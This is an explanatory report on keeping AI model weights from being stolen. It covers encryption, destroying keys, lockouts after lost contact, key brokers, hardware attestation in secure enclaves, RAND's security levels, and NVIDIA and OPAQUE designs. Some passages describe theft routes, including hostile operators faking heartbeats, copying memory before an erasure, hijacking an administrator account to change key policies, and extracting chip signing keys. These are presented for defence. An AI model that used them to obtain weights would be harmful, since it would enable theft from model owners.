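# Protecting AI model weights with key erasure and lockouts triggered by lost contact

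## Model weights, encryption keys and the ways a model can be stolen

Key erasure and lockouts are ways to make a stolen AI model useless to whoever took it. Both depend on encryption. The owner stores the model in scrambled form, so that running it takes a short secret key as well as the file. Key erasure means destroying every copy of that key, which leaves the file unreadable to everyone, including the owner. A model is locked out when it can no longer run, either because its key is gone or because its permission to run has lapsed. Some designs trigger a lockout automatically when the machine running the model has been out of contact for too long, and some when a sensor detects that somebody has opened the machine's case.

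### Why a copy is as good as the original

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's answers are good. After that they stay fixed. The code that runs the model is small by comparison. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the largest models of the time had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.

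One trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a ten-gigabit network link in about 13 minutes. A thief may need only 500 gigabytes, because models still perform decently with four bits, or half a byte, per weight, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND also thought that even a quarter of the weights might give dangerous capabilities if the model is built from many specialised sub-networks. Size still helps the defender somewhat, since sending a terabyte out of a building is easier to notice than sending an email.

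A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. The copy is identical and works just as well, and the thief avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for such a model to process about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the arrangement of the calculations, but RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them. *CloakLM* (2026), which describes a way of hiding weights in the memory of graphics processors, notes that a competitor can sell access to a stolen model, or train it further, at almost no extra cost.

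A developer also cannot supervise a stolen model. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, calls the safeguards on models whose weights are deliberately published "effectively meaningless", because anyone who has the weights can bypass them (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, October 2026). The same is true of stolen or leaked weights, and nobody can recall them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. The cases it cites are language models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

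### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

A cipher uses a key to turn readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes. The same key turns the ciphertext back into plaintext. The key that encrypts the weights, called the data key, is usually 256 bits long, and there are about 10^77 keys of that length, far too many to try. The owner of a terabyte of encrypted weights therefore has to keep only 32 bytes secret, about 30 billion times less data. Key erasure makes the weights unreadable by destroying those 32 bytes, which is quicker and more reliable than overwriting a terabyte on every disk that holds a copy. Owners commonly encrypt the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, so that they can store or send the data key safely.

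Good encryption schemes also detect changes to the ciphertext. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a design for running models on small devices, explains that without such a check, an attacker might flip bits in the encrypted file, watch how the model's answers change and work out the weights from that. Neither encryption nor the check prevents anyone from deleting or corrupting the file, so keeping the model available requires separate measures.

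Data is "at rest" when stored on a disk, "in transit" when crossing a network, and "in use" when a processor is working on it. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that traditional tools protect data at rest and in transit, with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, covering data in transit. RAND's guide to AI security controls, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends encrypting weights in both states and using hardware to encrypt them at rest.

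Weights in use are harder to protect because the machine has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Running a trained model, called inference, is mostly multiplication and addition. For example, an artificial neuron with the weights 0.5 and −2 and the inputs 4 and 3 computes 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −4. If the 0.5 were still encrypted, the processor would multiply 4 by a meaningless number. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but a large model does billions of these multiplications for every word, and in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the methods too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires.

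In practice, the host, the machine that runs the model, decrypts the weights when it loads the model and keeps them readable in memory while it serves users. *CloakLM* points out that one set of weights can stay unchanged through millions of requests, which gives an attacker plenty of time to try to steal the readable copy. A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer built so that even the operator cannot read it, reduces the number of people who can reach that copy but does not eliminate it.

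Encryption that protects a stolen file today may also be broken later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on December 2 that AI companies had told US security agencies of discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a National Security Agency warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, and someone who copies an encrypted model could do the same. The quantum attacks known so far mainly threaten the public-key methods computers use to exchange keys, and are much less of a threat to the 256-bit ciphers that protect bulk data. The likelier weak point for an encrypted weights file is therefore the transfer of its data key to the host. If a thief records that transfer and eventually decrypts it, destroying the owner's copy of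 the key will not protect the stolen file.

### Who takes part, and where the model runs

The model owner trained or paid for the model and wants to keep the weights secret. The host operator runs the machine. The key broker is a service that decides whether a host may have the data key and, if so, sends it. The thief wants to obtain the weights without the owner's consent, and may be an outsider, an employee of the owner or the host operator itself. One organisation often fills several of these roles. For example, a developer that serves its own model from its own building is owner, operator and broker. How much protection encryption adds depends a good deal on who controls the building that houses the machine.

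A developer that runs its own data centre chooses the guards, staff and network connections, so a thief has to break in or recruit an insider. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an extreme version of this setting, with purpose-built sites, one-way data links and mathematically verified designs for critical parts. RAND says that developers could build such sites today, but concedes that the limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security and emergency response. *CloakLM* describes commercial inference as spread across rented processors, shared data centres and distant regions, whereas training tends to stay on uniform clusters under tighter control.

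The owner of a model has no guards at a customer's servers. Banks or hospitals may want to run a leading model without sending their data to its developer, while the developer does not want to hand over the weights. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for this case. The model arrives fully encrypted on a machine that stays in the customer's physical possession. A key-release service checks evidence about the machine's hardware and software, and only then can the approved program read the weights, inside protected memory.

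Devices in the field, such as phones and vehicles, are the most exposed. *LoREnc* (2026), a method for encrypting part of a model's weights, starts from the fact that users of such devices can readily inspect the memory and analyse the stored files. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* likewise assumes that an adversary can get the encrypted model, and relies on a key that only the device's enclave can read. *LoREnc* does not cover direct leaks of the key or physical attacks that infer secrets from signals such as power use, both of which a thief who has the device would try. Field devices may also spend long periods without a network, which makes any rule based on lost contact hard to set.

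### Five thefts

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, and they leave the thief holding different goods.

A thief who copies an encrypted file from a disk, a backup or a network has the whole ciphertext but no key. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for distributing encrypted models, is designed to protect only against this thief, who can inspect, copy and try to reverse-engineer the file with any available tool. It assumes that the key broker is trustworthy and leaves the broker's protection to others. By the same reasoning, Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow owners to keep encrypted weights in storage that is less secure than the enclave that decrypts them.

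An attacker may seize the machine that holds the model, such as a drone that comes down in hostile territory or a server stolen in a burglary. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. If the machine is switched off when it is seized, it may hold only ciphertext and perhaps a wrapped key, but if it is running, the plaintext weights are in memory.

A hostile operator already controls the host, so they do not need to seize it. They may be a customer, cloud provider or employee who runs the host with the owner's permission and tries to extract the weights, or an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, designers of secure enclaves assume an attacker who controls everything on the machine outside the enclave. If the host has to send a heartbeat, a regular message showing that it is still present, a hostile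 operator can keep the messages going while trying to extract the weights from memory.

A thief who copies plaintext weights has the readable numbers on a machine of their choosing and doesn't need a key. The thief doesn't have to take them from the host, because weights usually exist unencrypted on the systems that trained them before the owner prepares them for deployment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup may undo all the protection around inference, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate attack route.

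The last of the five is a copied key. A 256-bit key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, short enough to photograph or copy by hand, and alarms set to detect terabyte-sized transfers will not detect it. The key is useless without the encrypted file, but a thief who has copied both can recover the plaintext. Sometimes a thief can decrypt the weights without ever seeing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the key service's policy to grant access, and has the service decrypt them.

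### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report sets out the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) usually used to assess defences against these kinds of theft. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop and includes the measures of the levels below it. Most of the measures concern staff, networks and buildings. Those for encryption, keys and enclaves are as follows.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds on encryption, keys and enclaves |
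|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption, in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | At least 256-bit encryption in storage; all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights and keys; staff reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Enclaves, where available, with protection against physical attack; the weights' key originates in the enclave and stays there |
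| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof hardware; no means of recovering a lost key |

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were the next step. In mid-2024, however, RAND did not consider the technology ready for production, and enclaves on graphics processors lacked protection against physical attack. The SL5 rule on lost keys matters for key erasure because keeping a way to recover a key helps prevent accidental loss of the model, but also means the owner cannot be sure of having destroyed the key.

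RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 specific controls against 31 attack vectors. RAND expects organisations to be able to put these controls in place within six to 12 months. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the claim. If the report is right, neither company yet has the defences that RAND thinks are necessary against more capable state-sponsored hackers.

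RAND's security levels are meant to keep the weights from getting out. The 2024 report explicitly does not cover how to limit the harm once they have, which is where key erasure and lockouts would have to be useful. It remains to work out which of the five thefts a destroyed key or an expired permission can still stop.

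## Making encrypted weights unreadable by destroying the key

An owner can delete only the copies of a file that they know about and can reach. With key erasure, they don't need to reach the copies. If the owner encrypted the weights before any copy left the building, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including one on a thief's disk in another country. For this to work, the owner has to find and destroy the key and any copies made of it.

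### An idea from backup tapes

In the 1990s, many organisations copied their whole file system to tape every month and kept the tapes indefinitely. Deleting a file therefore left old copies on many tapes, and an operator erasing them one by one might miss one. Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, proposed encrypting each file under its own random key before writing it to tape. When the user wants to delete the file, the system discards the key, which makes every copy on tape unreadable without anyone having to mount the tapes.

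Only the operating system was to have access to the key. Boneh and Lipton contrasted this with ordinary file encryption, where the owner holds the key and a court can order them to reveal it. An owner who has destroyed a key cannot be forced, tricked or bribed into handing it over.

The keys also needed a backup, because a disk crash would otherwise have made all the tapes unreadable. But if the keys were copied to tape unencrypted, they could still be read there after being deleted from the disk. Boneh and Lipton therefore proposed encrypting the file of keys under a master key, then making a new master key at every backup and destroying the previous one. A deleted key can still be recovered from the latest tape until the next backup replaces the master key, so with daily backups a deletion can take up to 24 hours to become final.

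In the Cypherpunks mailing-list thread *"Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996), Tim May objected that keys are data too, so the scheme only moves the problem from one set of data to another. He expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk that held the keys. May was right that the problem moves to the keys, but it also gets smaller, because guarding and then destroying one short master key is much easier than keeping track of every backup tape.

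### The steps and the keys

For a model, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The owner generates a data key of 256 random bits.
2. The owner encrypts the weights with authenticated encryption, which produces the ciphertext and short tags that reveal any change to it. AES-GCM, a widely used scheme, can process at most about 69 gigabytes in one go, so a terabyte needs at least 15 pieces. Each piece needs a different starting value, because repeating one under the same key leaks information about the plaintext. Numbering the pieces prevents anyone from swapping them unnoticed.
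3. The owner encrypts the data key with a wrapping key and destroys the plain copy of the data key.
4. The owner stores the ciphertext and the wrapping key apart. The wrapped data key can travel with the ciphertext, since it is useless alone. The wrapping key stays with the key broker, ideally inside a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without revealing them.
5. To end access, the owner destroys the data key or the wrapping key, in every copy.

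*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), demonstrates such a set-up with a small model that predicts diabetes risk. When an approved host asks for the data key, the broker fetches it from a separate key management system and encrypts it with another wrapping key. The broker can then encrypt that wrapping key with the host's public key, so that only the host can remove both layers of encryption. The demonstration ends with the host clearing the decrypted model from memory, and does not include destroying the data key.

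Larger systems often add a root key, which encrypts the wrapping keys. Destroying a key higher in the hierarchy makes more data unreadable.

| Key destroyed | What becomes unreadable | When the erasure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | All weights encrypted under it | A plain copy of the data key survives, or a wrapped copy and its wrapping key do |
| Wrapping key | All data keys wrapped under it, and their weights | A data key survives in plain form or wrapped under a different key |
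| Root key | All wrapping keys under it, and everything they protect | A wrapping key or data key survives in plain form |

Destroying the wrapping key is usually more practical than destroying the wrapped data keys, because the wrapping key can stay on one device, while copies of the data keys may have spread with the ciphertext to places the owner cannot reach.

A hard disk that writes 250 megabytes a second needs 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes, to overwrite a terabyte. Overwriting a 32-byte key at that speed takes about a tenth of a microsecond, plus perhaps ten milliseconds for the disk to reach the right place. Overwriting ten one-terabyte copies of the weights one after another takes 11 hours, while destroying the key takes no longer than it does for one copy.

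Once the key is destroyed, a thief who has only the ciphertext would have to guess it. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would take an average of about 2 × 10^51 years to find a 256-bit key and about five trillion years to find a 128-bit key. These figures assume that the key is random. If a faulty generator had only 2^40 possible starting states, one of those computers would need about 18 minutes to try every key the generator could have produced.

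### What the official standards require

NIST's guide to wiping storage devices covers making data unreadable by destroying the key, which it calls cryptographic erase. The current revision replaced the 2014 text in September 2025. In that July's draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) classed cryptographic erase as a form of "purge", meaning that even a state-of-the-art laboratory could not feasibly recover the data. They noted that it typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only option for cloud storage, where the customer has no access to the physical disks.

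The draft recommended considering cryptographic erase when these conditions hold:

- The owner encrypted all the data before storing it.
- The owner knows where on the device the keys are and can wipe those places.
- The owner wipes every copy of the keys that encrypted the data.
- If wrapping keys protect the data keys, the owner can wipe the wrapping keys as well.
- The device has clear commands for carrying out the erasure.

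Chandramouli and Hibbard ruled out cryptographic erase if sensitive data was stored on the device before encryption was switched on, or if nobody knows whether it was. AI developers save a model's weights repeatedly during training. A developer that saved these copies to unencrypted disks and encrypted only the finished model could not use cryptographic erase to clean those disks.

Keys that exist outside the device are the other main exception. The draft advised against trusting cryptographic erase where someone has backed up the keys or stored them with a third party, unless the organisation is highly confident in how and where those copies are kept. It also urged caution about software-only encryption, which tends to leave keys in ordinary files. Erasing such a key might be a good way to wipe a lost phone quickly, but an organisation should combine it with another method unless it is sure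 that all the copies are gone.

These warnings apply to almost any design with a key broker, because the broker keeps its keys outside the machine that stores the weights. According to NIST's notice of the final guidelines, the September text clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable and allows organisations to erase more types of key. BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, summarises the final text as requiring a security strength of at least 128 bits and detailed records of each erasure. Its summary still includes the warning about keys backed up or stored elsewhere.

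Even a message confirming the erasure may be unreliable. The July draft includes a sample statement that a manufacturer might publish about its drive. In the sample, if the drive finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if everything else went well. An owner who depends on key erasure would want the drive to report a failure.

NIST has a separate standard for the hardware and software modules that hold keys, FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), and federal agencies have to use modules validated against it. It builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which defines four security levels and sets rules for zeroization. Zeroization means destroying stored keys so that nobody can retrieve or reuse them. At Level 1 the operator may do this by a manual procedure, such as reformatting a disk,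 and a September 2025 entry in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) confirms that procedural zeroization belongs to that level. At Levels 2 and 3 the module has to overwrite its unprotected keys itself and signal when it has finished. At Level 4 it has to do so immediately and without interruption, and destroy encrypted keys too.

Below Level 4, a wrapped data key can survive a zeroization that complies with the standard. This is harmless if no copy of the wrapping key remains. But if a backup elsewhere still holds the wrapping key, the data key can be recovered even after the module has destroyed its own keys.

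### Where copies of a key survive

*The Ephemerizer* (Perlman, 2005) lists backup media and swap space among the places where deleted data can remain. Swap space is the part of a disk where an operating system puts the contents of memory when memory runs short. Even if a program holds a key only in memory and overwrites it after use, the operating system may already have written a copy to disk. Crash reports and virtual machine snapshots can also contain keys copied from memory.

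Key services replicate customers' keys and back them up so that the failure of one machine doesn't make a customer's data unreadable. A deletion has to reach all of these copies. Services also guard against accidental deletion. Amazon's key management service, for example, waits seven to 30 days before deleting a key, and the customer can cancel the deletion during that time. An attacker who has taken over the owner's administrator account could cancel it too.

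Boneh and Lipton suggested a way to back up the key without storing whole copies of it. The owner splits the key into shares, gives one to each of several servers, and chooses how many shares are needed to rebuild it. With five servers and a threshold of three, the key survives if two servers crash, and two dishonest servers that secretly keep their shares cannot rebuild it. To destroy the key, the owner needs three of the five servers to delete their shares.

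Logs and configuration files are easy to overlook. In Bartock and colleagues' demonstration, a settings file contains the broker's administrator password, and they advise deleting it after setting up a production system. Their script also prints the wrapped data key on screen, so anyone who saves the output has a copy. That copy is harmless while the host's private key stays secret, but RSA, the public-key method used, is vulnerable to quantum attack, so an attacker could eventually recover the data key from an old log.

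Flash memory, which solid-state drives and phones use for storage, creates a further problem because overwriting a key may not erase it. Flash cells wear out if they are rewritten too often, so the drive spreads writes across them. When a program overwrites a key, the drive typically writes the new value to different cells and marks the old ones as free. The old key stays there until the drive clears those cells for reuse. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that a user may be unable to reach such cells with ordinary read and write commands.

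In *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei and colleagues applied standard procedures for wiping individual files and then read the memory chips directly. On the solid-state drives, between 4% and 75% of a file's contents remained. One drive's built-in erase command reported success but left all the data intact. Drives have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

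*Self-Encrypting Deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) later reported the same weakness in key storage on drives that encrypt everything written to them. Samsung's 840 EVO kept its data key in a wear-leveled area, so after a user set a password to protect the key, an older, unprotected copy could remain in the chips. The safest course is never to write an unencrypted key to flash. The owner can store wrapped (encrypted) keys there and keep the wrapping key in a device whose controller can erase the exact cells that hold it.

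### One key for each deployment

If a developer supplies its model to 20 customers, the simplest arrangement is to encrypt the weights once and give every customer's host the same data key. A thief who gets the key from the worst-defended customer can then decrypt a copy taken from any other customer or from the developer's download server. If each host has a 2% chance of leaking its key each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks it in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Destroying the key to cut off one customer would also cut off the other 19.

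If each deployment has its own data key, a thief who has stolen one customer's encrypted file needs that customer's key to open it, so the chance of a leak that opens the file falls back to 2%. Perlman's *File System Design with Assured Delete* similarly supports custom keys for different classes of data, so an owner can delete one class and keep the rest.

Encrypting each customer's copy with a separate key does not protect the weights from a thief who takes both the file and the key from any one customer. All 20 ciphertexts decrypt to the same weights, so destroying the other 19 keys makes no difference.

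Using a separate data key for each customer also takes more storage and time. For 20 customers, the keys take up only 640 bytes, but the developer has to produce 20 different ciphertexts of a terabyte each. The developer could instead send everyone the same ciphertext and wrap its single data key 20 times, with a different wrapping key for each customer. The broker could still cut off customers one by one, but every host would hold the same data key in memory, so a single leak would open every copy.

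### What the owner loses

The owner loses little by destroying a deployment's key if the weights also exist elsewhere under a different key. RAND recommends backing up model weights regularly and storing the backups in secure locations. With such a backup, the owner can encrypt the weights under a new data key and send them out again. Because mistakes are easy to undo, the owner can destroy a key on suspicion of theft alone.

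The master copy does not include anything the customer has added. If a hospital trained the model further on its own records and stored the result only under the deployment's key, destroying the key makes that work unrecoverable, along with any other data encrypted under the key.

If there is no master copy, destroying the key makes the model unreadable to the owner as well as the thief. Blaze's *Key Management in an Encrypting File System* points out that strong encryption lets only key holders read the data, so an organisation's security often conflicts with its need to manage its own information. The owner of a leading model who lost the key would have to pay to train it again.

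The owner wants the master copy's key to survive fires, crashes and forgetful staff, so will probably keep several copies of the key. Each extra copy makes it harder to be sure that the key has been destroyed everywhere. Key erasure is therefore best suited to copies of the weights that the owner can do without. To protect the master copy, the owner has to rely more on guards, isolated networks and strict limits on access.

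### Erasing the key at the broker or on the host

In the arrangement above, the host stores the ciphertext and the wrapped data key, and needs the broker to unwrap the key each time it loads the model. If the owner destroys the wrapping key at the broker, the files become useless on any machine that still needs the broker to unwrap the data key. This works even if the machine is switched off, disconnected or under a thief's full control.

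For example, suppose burglars unplug and steal a server on Saturday night, and the owner finds out on Monday. The disk contains only the encrypted weights and a wrapped data key. Once the owner destroys the wrapping key at the broker, the burglars can no longer get the weights from the disk. This works only if the broker has not already released the data key to them, so the broker needs a reliable way to tell an approved host from a stolen one.

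The broker does not need to store a key for each customer. Boneh and Lipton described an internet server that generates a new public and private key every day. Each site encrypts its own master key with the day's public key and keeps the result on its own tape. When the server deletes an old private key, the master keys encrypted with the matching public key become unreadable, wherever the tapes are. Perlman similarly has an outside party, called an "ephemerizer", manage short-lived keys, arguing that it is difficult to keep keys safely for a while and then destroy every copy. The owner still has to trust that the outside party really deletes its keys. Boneh and Lipton relied on its commercial interest in being trustworthy, and on splitting keys among several servers.

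Destroying the wrapping key at the broker does not affect anything the host has already decrypted. A host that is running when the owner destroys the key has the weights, and perhaps the data key, in memory and can keep serving the model until it restarts. Stopping it sooner requires erasing the host's own memory.

Remote erasure requires the host to receive the order, have power and run the erasing code correctly. A hostile operator can block the order, freeze the machine, or copy the memory before letting the erasure go ahead, which would look normal to the owner. In Bartock and colleagues' demonstration, a script sends the host a request to clear the decrypted model and receives a standard web success code. A modified program could send the same code and keep the model. Designers try to take the decision away from the operator with timers that erase the key after a period without contact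 and sensors that erase it when someone opens the case.

An owner who suspects a theft should therefore destroy the broker's key first, because the thief cannot block that step, and then order the host to erase its memory.

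## Releasing the key only to a machine that proves what it is running

Before the broker sends a data key to a machine, it requires attestation, in which the machine's hardware signs a statement about what the machine is and which software it is running. The broker sends the key only if the owner has approved that software and it is running in a secure enclave, where the operator should not be able to read the memory. A password stored on the machine would not be enough, because a burglar who stole the disk would also get the password, and a hostile operator could read it at any time.

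### How an enclave keeps the operator out

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read every program's memory. Rented servers usually also have a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can read the memory of each. An enclave uses hardware to block this access. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. According to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. The processor also detects attempts to corrupt the memory or restore old contents.

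Intel's earlier design, SGX, protected single programs. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) says that SGX's complexity, limited compatibility and slowness held back its adoption. Protecting a whole virtual machine lets owners run existing software unchanged, but requires them to trust a complete operating system inside the enclave.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had an enclave mode since the H100. The processor and the GPU set up a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, encryption on the newer Blackwell generation also covers the links between up to eight GPUs. Accounts differ on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. Schambach and colleagues attribute the memory's protection to isolation from the rest of the machine,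 while Asad and Grunseid, and the infrastructure company Corvex (2026), describe the memory as encrypted. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can physically reach the memory chips.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to get the weights into such a GPU. In one, only the GPU can obtain the data key, and the processor passes on ciphertext it cannot read. In the other, an enclave on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, so the owner has to trust two enclaves. NVIDIA's design for proprietary models uses the second method. An accelerator without an enclave mode can be attached to the processor's enclave, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say is "not airtight".

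### The hardware key and the measured start-up

Attestation would be worthless if an attacker could imitate an enclave in software. NVIDIA therefore fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and no software can read it. Each time the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key, signs it with the fused key, and then uses it to sign reports. Anyone checking a report can follow the chain of signatures back to NVIDIA. On Intel machines, a small separate enclave signs the reports with a key that Intel has certified.

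The reports identify software by its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, that changes if even one bit of the software changes. In a measured start-up, each component fingerprints the next one before running it, from the firmware to the operating system and often on to the program itself. The hardware combines the results in a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

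If an intruder substitutes an operating system that copies memory to disk, the register ends up with a different value, even if every other component is genuine. The intruder cannot change the register back to the approved value afterwards, because that would require finding an input that produces it.

### One key release from start to finish

Designs differ in detail. A release that follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with the GPU checks that Schambach and colleagues describe, runs like this:

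1. The host starts the approved program in an enclave, and the program asks the broker for the data key.
2. The broker replies with a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once. Replaying a recording of an earlier request will fail because it contains a different number.
3. The program generates a temporary pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and the temporary public key. The GPU signs its own report, also with a nonce.
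5. The broker checks both chains of signatures and asks whether the manufacturers have revoked any of the certificates. It compares the measurements with approved values, which for the GPU's firmware and driver come from NVIDIA.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The program decrypts the data key and then the weights inside protected memory, and sends the weights to the GPU over the encrypted link.

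The temporary key prevents a thief from using another machine's evidence. Suppose the thief runs a modified program on machine A and can also send requests to an approved machine, B. A asks the broker for the data key, receives a nonce and forwards it to B. B returns genuine evidence, which A passes on to the broker. The signatures are valid and the nonce is fresh, so a broker that relied on those checks alone would give the thief the data key. But the evidence also contains B's temporary public key. The broker encrypts the data key with it, so A cannot read the reply. If A substitutes its own public key, B's signature no longer matches and the broker refuses the request.

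This protection fails if someone has extracted a chip's signing key, because they can then sign a report with any measurement and public key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief made it. Physical attacks that extract signing keys exist, and the broker can refuse a stolen key only after the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

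### What each party still has to trust

The model owner no longer has to trust the host's administrators, operating system or hypervisor. The owner does have to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD to have designed the chips correctly, kept the signing keys secret and published accurate lists of revoked certificates. The owner also has to trust the broker and the program that decrypts the weights.

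A customer who sends prompts to the model trusts the same chips, and also trusts the program not to pass those prompts to the model owner. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that the owner's program might also put the machine's operator at risk, because it could contain malicious code that tries to escape into the rest of the operator's systems.

Enclaves cannot guarantee that a model stays available, because the operator can refuse to start the program or stop it at any time. This is acceptable for an owner worried about theft, since stopping the program does not reveal the weights.

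### NVIDIA's design for customers' machines

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture (last updated June 1, 2026) for running proprietary models on customers' machines. One version uses Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. The model provider builds and signs the program, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The customer's platform operator prepares the servers. Kubernetes then starts the program in a small virtual machine of its own, which requests the key.

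In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to fail closed, withholding the key if there is a mismatch. The system must also log each attestation and key release without recording prompts, answers, keys or weights. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows the program to write readable weights to encrypted storage inside the virtual machine if the policy permits, and requires it to clear temporary copies at shutdown.

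The platform operator helps register the approved measurements, but the model owner does not trust the operator. If the operator could add the measurement of a modified program, it would get the key by following the normal procedure. The owner therefore needs the final say over which measurements the broker accepts.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for virtual machines describes a second version that doesn't use Kubernetes. The model provider loads the keys and the release policy into an on-premises key service. If that service is in the customer's building, the owner can no longer count on destroying the key remotely, because the customer could disconnect the service first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn more generally that whoever controls the key service's machine may be able to decrypt the weights if only software rules protect the key.

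### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI programs in enclaves, published an open standard for deciding when to release a key in September 2026. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the standard in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Each model comes with a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest.

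In advance, the broker stores the identity of the manifest it will accept. Otherwise an attacker could write a new manifest approving a modified program, sign it with their own keys and present it with the request. The release uses a single-use nonce and a temporary public key, as in the steps above. The program must also keep renewing its permission, or stop and wipe its key. NVIDIA, by contrast, describes attestation as typically happening once, at start-up.

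OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the standard, covering manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models. Its reference software passes all of them. In a separate example, the broker released a placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused it to one with a different measurement.

The public example runs the broker and the program in one ordinary process on one computer, with fake hardware evidence and no weights loaded. The 91 tests use fake manufacturer certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. They help find mistakes in the release rules, but they cannot show that an enclave keeps an operator out or that the program erases a key from memory. Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification.

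According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works with real hardware, but they do not show how the system holds up under attack. An owner would also have to repeat the test on the machines they plan to use.

### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic design the enclave program as a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, because anyone with the file could extract them. The loader fetches the encrypted weights and the key through a single connection to the host. They consider three places for the key service.

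| Location of the key service | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's account with the cloud company that runs the host | It may already support checking enclaves | The cloud company, or a thief who takes over the account, could decrypt the weights |
| A machine the owner controls | The cloud company cannot change the release rules | The owner has to build the service securely, check attestations correctly and protect an outside connection |
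| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave, which suits RAND's SL4 and SL5 | Some enclaves lack permanent storage or a source of secret random numbers |

One way around the lack of storage is to keep the enclave running and hold the key only in its memory. Any loss of power would then erase the key without an order from the owner, even if the cause was an ordinary power cut.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model has to load. An intruder who found a way to request the key could then do so only during those short periods. They also recommend logging every decryption so that the owner can spot unauthorised ones.

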